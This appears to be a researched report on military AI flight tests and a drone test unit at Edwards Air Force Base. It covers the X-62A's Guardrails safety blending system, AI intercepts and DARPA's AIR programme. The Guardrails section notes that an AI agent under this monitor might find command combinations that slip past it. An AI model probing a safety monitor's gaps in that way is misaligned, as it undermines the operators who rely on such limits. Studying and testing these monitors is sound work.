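In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a safety system called Guardrails on the X-62A with the Test Pilot School. As the aircraft approaches a limit, Guardrails gradually mixes the pilot's commands with those of a safe backup manoeuvre. A monitor that simply switches the autonomy off is poorly suited to dogfights, because a fighter spends much of a dogfight near its limits.

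The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn. Many times a second, in effect, the software asks what would happen if the aircraft began that turn now. It predicts the path and finds the smallest safety margin along it, *h*. It also checks that the aircraft could complete the turn. The software then calculates:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

where λ = e^(−βh) as long as *h* is positive, and β is a constant that the designers choose. Far from any limit, *h* is large, λ is almost zero and the pilot hardly notices the system. When βh falls to 3, the backup has about 5 percent of the control. At 0.7 it has half. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. If the pilot turns away from the limit, the margin grows and control returns smoothly.

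Singletary and colleagues prove that this rule keeps an aircraft inside its limits, provided the aircraft behaves like their mathematical model and the backup manoeuvre is safe. The model is much simpler than an F-16, because it treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores the wind, so the proof needed flight tests to back it up.

Between 9 and 20 September 2024 the team completed 14 test points in five flights. In one, the software kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above that range and then dive below it. In another, the pilot pulled hard on the stick to exceed a limit of 4 g, or four times the normal force of gravity. The software enforced this limit by capping the command, but the measured force still exceeded it by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond.

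The paper counts all 14 points as successes. An extra fraction of a g is unlikely to hurt a pilot, but a similar overshoot could matter more if the limit were the distance to another aircraft, which these tests did not include. The tests also had a human pilot at the controls throughout. Guardrails can in principle supervise an AI agent in the same way. A pilot trying to break the rules is a demanding substitute for an agent, but an agent might find combinations of commands that a person would not try.

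### A real sensor and a real target

The AI agents in the early X-62A flights did not have to find their opponents. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School when the ACE flights were publicized in 2024 and later managed research at DARPA, said the agents had "perfect" information. This made their task easier than that of a pilot in combat, who has to work from sensor data that may be late, noisy or wrong.

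The school removed part of that advantage in April 2026, in a test programme called HAVE HEAT. Engineers fitted the X-62A with Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared sensor that tracks aircraft by their heat instead of radar. The pod tracked a real T-38 jet and fed its data to an AI agent, which steered the X-62A into position to intercept. The agent was made by Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced aircraft division. *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (Lockheed Martin, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Integrating the agents with the X-62A and testing them on the ground took three months.

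Lockheed Martin does not give the number of attempts, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the 27 intercepts. An intercept meant only reaching a suitable position, and the target was a single aircraft. Still, HAVE HEAT tested the link from the sensor through the agent to the controls, which cannot be tested with simulated detections. Eaton's method for small drones included the same step.

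The school's Research Division ran HAVE HEAT alongside HAVE HOLIDAYS, which installed another developer's agent and tested stricter rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within their operators' limits. According to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, this work was prompted by an upgrade from the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center, which had also paid for TACE. The next phase will add a radar, more computing power and modern data links. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that researchers want to test several sensors, combat systems and agents together.

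Neither Kohler nor Lockheed Martin credits AFRL or DARPA with HAVE HEAT. The school's X-62A now has other customers. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its software had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the aircraft, again with the school, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*.

### DARPA after the dogfights

DARPA moved away from Edwards with ACE's successor, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which deals with groups of aircraft fighting beyond visual range. DARPA's *AIR* divides the research into building fast, accurate combat models that represent uncertainty and improve with more data, and developing agents that can coordinate tactics in real time when conditions change or an enemy tries to deceive them.

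AIR uses F-16s from the operational fleet, which engineers have fitted with an autonomy kit under a joint Air Force and DARPA project called VENOM. The kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. On 16 July, DARPA (2026) announced the first AI-controlled flight testing, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The tests are due to start with dogfights, then move to one-on-one fights at growing distances, then to two against two and four against four. A new human pilot may need one to two years to become proficient at four against four. DARPA has invested more than $132 million in AIR, according to Aerospace America, and expects to pass its agents to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme.

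Valpiani was too sweeping when he told the magazine that all earlier DARPA and Air Force research on AI combat had relied on some form of simulation. The school had flown HAVE HEAT three months before, and its agent used a live sensor against a live aircraft. AIR's use of the standard F-16 is more distinctive. The X-62A is one of a kind, so an agent that works on it may still have trouble with the sensors and communications that ordinary squadrons use.

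AFRL remains involved. Terry Wilson, who ran its air combat programme on the X-62A in 2022, is now AIR's deputy programme manager. Valpiani's move from the school to DARPA is another sign that the same people work on these projects under different organisations, so it is easy to credit the wrong one.

### Which flights belong to the unit?

The Emerging Technologies unit has a documented part in Skyborg's flights at Edwards, but the credits for the X-62A name other organizations. AFRL's account of the December 2022 flights lists the laboratory, DARPA, the Test Pilot School and the Air Force Test Center. For ACE, Kohler's 2024 release adds Johns Hopkins University, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and five companies, but not the unit. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) places all the combat demonstrations at the school.

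The credit to the Test Center could refer to the unit or equally to any other squadron in the 412th Test Wing, which the Center commands. Kohler was writing for the wing, which had good reason to mention the unit if it had played a formal part. The Air Force did name the unit in both Skyborg releases.

The closest link between the unit and the school's X-62A is in the 412th Test Wing's notice about the unit's 2023 reorganisation. The wing wrote that a planned building would bring the unit's members closer to projects that "historically require consistent collaboration", and gave the X-62A as an example. Air Force Test Center's *Emerging Tech CTF Joins 416th FLTS*, a revised version of the notice, keeps that wording. Members of the unit may well have helped with the X-62A, but the notice does not identify who collaborated, on which flights or in what role, so it is too vague to credit the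 unit with any of the AI flights.

There is even less evidence of direct work with DARPA. Thuloweit's 2016 list of partners includes the agency but no joint project. DARPA's later AI flights at Edwards used the school's aircraft, and AIR has moved to Eglin, where the 96th Test Wing is host.

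## How is the unit organised today, and what does it test?

The Emerging Technologies Integrated Test Force is one of three test forces in the Airpower Foundations Combined Test Force, which the 416th Flight Test Squadron leads. The three share people and equipment, and the other two test the F-16 and the T-7A Red Hawk, a new training jet. The Emerging Technologies unit was a separate combined test force until 7 June 2023, when it joined the squadron and Maj. Phillip Woodhull took command from Lt. Col. Adam Brooks. Until then, the 412th Test Wing wrote, it had been a "satellite unit" staffed by airmen from across the base.

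The chain of command therefore runs from the Air Force Test Center to the 412th Test Wing, the wing's Operations Group, the 416th squadron and finally the unit. Lt. Col. Michael Pacini, who commanded the squadron, said the name "Airpower Foundations" reflected work beyond fighters, such as supplying chase aircraft and targets for other units' tests. The wing's first notice called this combined test force "newly established", but another version calls it "renamed", which suggests that an existing test force got a new title and some new members.

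### What the unit stood to gain or lose

Pacini expected the merger to give the squadron's people wider experience and to combine traditional flight testing with faster, more experimental work. Woodhull looked forward to a "rapid idea-to-flight pipeline for our most creative ideas". The wing said shared resources would let more airmen and companies plan and fly tests. It gave no figures for the unit's staff or project times, so there is no baseline for judging whether projects became faster.

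Judging from the structure, the most likely gain is a steadier supply of people, because a unit that borrows its staff can lose them whenever their home squadrons get busy. The squadron also had relevant experience. Pacini mentioned its work on Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance, which takes control of a fighter when the pilot is about to hit the ground. TACE, the watchdog system on the unit's small drones, works on a similar principle.

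The unit's work probably gets lower priority under this arrangement. The F-16 and the T-7A have programme offices with budgets and deadlines, so a drone experiment costing a few thousand dollars would be easy to postpone when engineers or range time ran short. The unit also gained a layer of management. In 2016 Riley talked of personally reassuring the commander of the Operations Group, but his successors have a squadron commander in between. A fighter squadron's habits also come from tests in which a mistake can kill a pilot, so they could delay a flight by a seven-pound drone. These drawbacks are inferences, as neither Pacini nor Woodhull discussed any.

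The unit's location may have helped it keep some independence. The wing first announced that the unit would move into a planned extension of the squadron's headquarters. Two days later, the Air Force Test Center said in a revised notice that the unit would keep using its facilities at North Base, a separate part of Edwards, and that the 4,652-square-foot extension would bring its members closer to other projects.

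The revised notice gives the reason for keeping North Base as Agility Prime, an Air Force programme that works with companies developing electric aircraft that take off vertically. One of them, Joby Aviation, makes a piloted air taxi, which is very different from a hand-launched drone. Neither notice explains what the unit would test on it. A pilot from another unit made the programme's best-known early flight. In March 2022 Edwards Air Force Base reported that Capt. Terrance McKenna of the 370th Flight Test Squadron, a reserve unit, had made the first flight by an Air Force pilot in an aircraft of this kind.

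### Is the Experimental Test Force the same unit?

By December 2025 the 412th Test Wing was running drone events through the Experimental Test Force. Kohler (2026), in *Edwards launches "Game of Drones" to help deliver Drone Dominance*, places it in the Airpower Foundations Combined Test Force and describes its focus as "industry integration" across small drones, advanced sensors and other emerging technologies.

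The Experimental Test Force is probably the Emerging Technologies unit under a new name. An undated organisation list from Edwards Air Force Base shows the Emerging Technologies Integrated Test Force under the 416th squadron but no Experimental Test Force, which would make sense if the list predates a renaming. The newer unit has the same parent squadron and works on the same class of aircraft. It also has drone facilities at North Base, where its commander, Maj. Christopher Vorgert, received visitors in January 2026. One squadron would be unlikely to run two separate units with so much in common.

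Still, neither Kohler nor the base's other releases on the Experimental Test Force mention a renaming. The wing might instead have created a new unit and given it the old one's people and buildings, or merged the old one with something else. If the organisation list is older than the change, it would look the same in either case. The Air Force has yet to publish an order or a history that settles the question.

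The Experimental Test Force belongs to the 412th Test Wing and is separate from the similarly named Experimental Operations Unit, which consists of operators learning to use Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of the new Collaborative Combat Aircraft. The Experimental Operations Unit has flown the YFQ-44A at Edwards. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*, that exercise took place under Air Combat Command, which supplies the Air Force's fighter squadrons, and the 412th Test Wing provided support.

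### Game of Drones

The Experimental Test Force held its first "Game of Drones" on 8–12 December 2025 on Rogers Dry Lake, the enormous flat lakebed beside the Edwards runways. Six companies and engineers from AFRL spent the week flying small drones and trying out related equipment. Kohler lists four subjects:

- controlling different makers' drones through compatible systems
- countering hostile drones
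- 3D-printing aircraft in the field
- flying autonomous swarms

The organisers went from the idea to a week of flying in less than four months. That is quick for a military test range, but it doesn't show how well the aircraft flew.

Their partner was US-X (Unmanned Systems–Experimental), a new part of the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA). The agency usually checks that military contractors deliver what they have promised. US-X held its establishment ceremony at Edwards on 23 September 2025, and a drone delivered the unit's colours, according to a photo caption in Edwards Air Force Base's *DCMA champions 'Drone Dominance' objectives*. "Drone Dominance" is the Pentagon's effort to buy small drones quickly and in large numbers.

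Kohler announced that the event would return in March 2026, but the second one probably took place in July. Its official name, Game of Drones 26-2, suggests that it was the second of the government's 2026 financial year. That year began in October 2025, so the December event would have been the first. *Newest sUAS technology demonstrated at Game of Drones 26-2* (Casem, 2026) dates the second event to 13–16 July in the text but 16 June in the photo captions. The file number of one of those photos contains the date 15 July, so June is almost certainly a mistake.

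One aim of these events is to have a team design, assemble and fly a drone in a single day. In July, the company Titan Dynamics launched a drone it had rapidly 3D-printed. Brig. Gen. Mark Massaro, commander of the Air Force Test Center, also came to hear from the companies, a sign of interest well above squadron level.

Accounts differ on whose event Game of Drones was. The base's photo captions name the Experimental Test Force as the host. *'Game of Drones' highlights Edwards Air Force Base* (Kaneshiro, 2026), written for the contract agency, credits the agency's team with developing and sponsoring the event "in cooperation with" the test force. Both accounts can be true if the agency paid for the event and set its purpose while the test force provided the range and ran the flying. It would be wrong to treat the event as the unit's project alone.

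At the third event, in September 2026, a company called Ornadyne flew the O1, a drone that resembles a crow and flies by flapping its wings. Nieberg (2026), in *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection*, reports that the drone got past other companies' detection systems in Ornadyne's first test against them. Armen Arakelyan, a co-founder of Ornadyne, said that people and detection systems "can misclassify it as a bird".

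A radar that classifies the O1 as a bird has still detected it, and the radar's makers may be able to retrain the software that distinguishes drones from birds. Nieberg's article doesn't give the number of flights, the distances or how often the detectors misclassified the O1. The result is a good reason to run a longer test that includes real crows for comparison.

### How a company gets onto the range

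A start-up that wants to test a drone at Edwards needs an agreement first, usually a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which the 412th Test Wing has the authority to sign. Federal law lets a government laboratory contribute staff, facilities and equipment to joint research with a company, but not money. The company can contribute any of these as well as money. The two sides agree in advance on the work and on who will own any resulting inventions.

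A CRADA can be quick because it is not a purchase contract, so the Air Force doesn't have to hold a competition or state a formal need for the product. The company gets the use of restricted airspace, the lakebed and work shelters, along with advice from test engineers, and the Air Force gets an early look at the technology. Riley offered drone makers much the same exchange in 2016. However, the company has to cover its own costs, and a successful flight earns it nothing directly.

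The unit looks for such companies with the help of the Griffiss Institute, a non-profit from Rome, New York, that connects military laboratories with industry. On 22 January 2026 they held an open house for seven start-ups from the region, as Duchscherer and Kohler (2026) report in *Experimental Test Force partners with Griffiss Institute to bridge sUAS industry engagement*. The institute advertised another for May and a third for 3 September. According to the Griffiss Institute's *T3 Open House @ Edwards AFB*, visitors in September would meet the unit's director, its chief engineer and its autonomy, operations and business teams. Every visitor had to be a US citizen and get clearance beforehand.

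### From the lakebed to the approved list

US-X manages the Blue List, the Pentagon's catalogue of approved small drones and parts. The list grew out of Blue UAS, an earlier programme at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology. DroneLife's *New online platform aims to accelerate access to approved UAS and components* (2025) reports that the list's website opened on 3 December 2025, five days before the first Game of Drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Blue UAS Moves Out of DIU to DCMA, New Portal Launches* explains that military units can use the site to see which drones are approved, how assessors judged them and how to order them through existing contracts.

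Game of Drones is supposed to supply evidence for the list. Companies fly their drones, military users comment on the spot, and the performance data and comments help identify designs worth approving. According to Casem's photo captions, the evaluations "will help accelerate placement" on the list. A good flight does not guarantee a place, because approval also depends on things that a flight cannot show, such as whether the drone's parts and software are secure. The September open house covered components that comply with Congress's limits on foreign, mainly Chinese, suppliers.

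Neither Kohler nor Casem names a drone that reached the Blue List because of its flights at Edwards, so the value of this route is still unproven. Drone makers can also win large orders through the Drone Dominance programme, which runs its own competitions, called Gauntlets. After the second Gauntlet, the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*.

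Col. Dustin Thomas, who commands US-X, told Kaneshiro that Game of Drones was meant to collect "operational test data" and that he eventually wanted to "crowdsource operational testing" across government, industry and the forces. This is a departure for Edwards, where most testing is developmental. Pooling results from many users could reveal faults that a short official trial would miss. But companies have an incentive to share results from good flights but not bad ones, so a shared database would need rules about reporting failures.

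### How far the work has moved since 2016

Edwards Air Force Base described the unit's founding mission as providing "agile, innovative flight test capabilities for emerging technologies". Much of its present work fits that description. The aircraft are still small and cheap, many of the ideas come from outside companies, and the main attraction is the airspace. Thomas thinks cheap commercial drones need a different kind of evaluation from traditional military systems, and Riley and Eaton argued something similar a decade ago.

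The biggest improvement is the link to buyers. After the C-17 inspections, Eaton asked for users and acquisition contacts, and Game of Drones brings both to the lakebed. The unit also has a wider range of customers, since the Blue List serves all the armed forces. Defending against drones is now as much a part of its work as flying them.

Autonomy is less prominent than it was. *Maj. Dan Riley* (Clemens, 2016) described the new unit's purpose as developing methods for testing autonomous systems and small drones. The unit still has an autonomy team, and swarming is on the Game of Drones programme. But Kohler and Casem do not mention TACE or describe any test of how a drone reaches its decisions. The events suit questions that a company can answer in a few days, such as whether a printed aircraft flies or whether a radar detects it. Testing Riley's survey drone would require many more flights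 and a record of what the software was doing.
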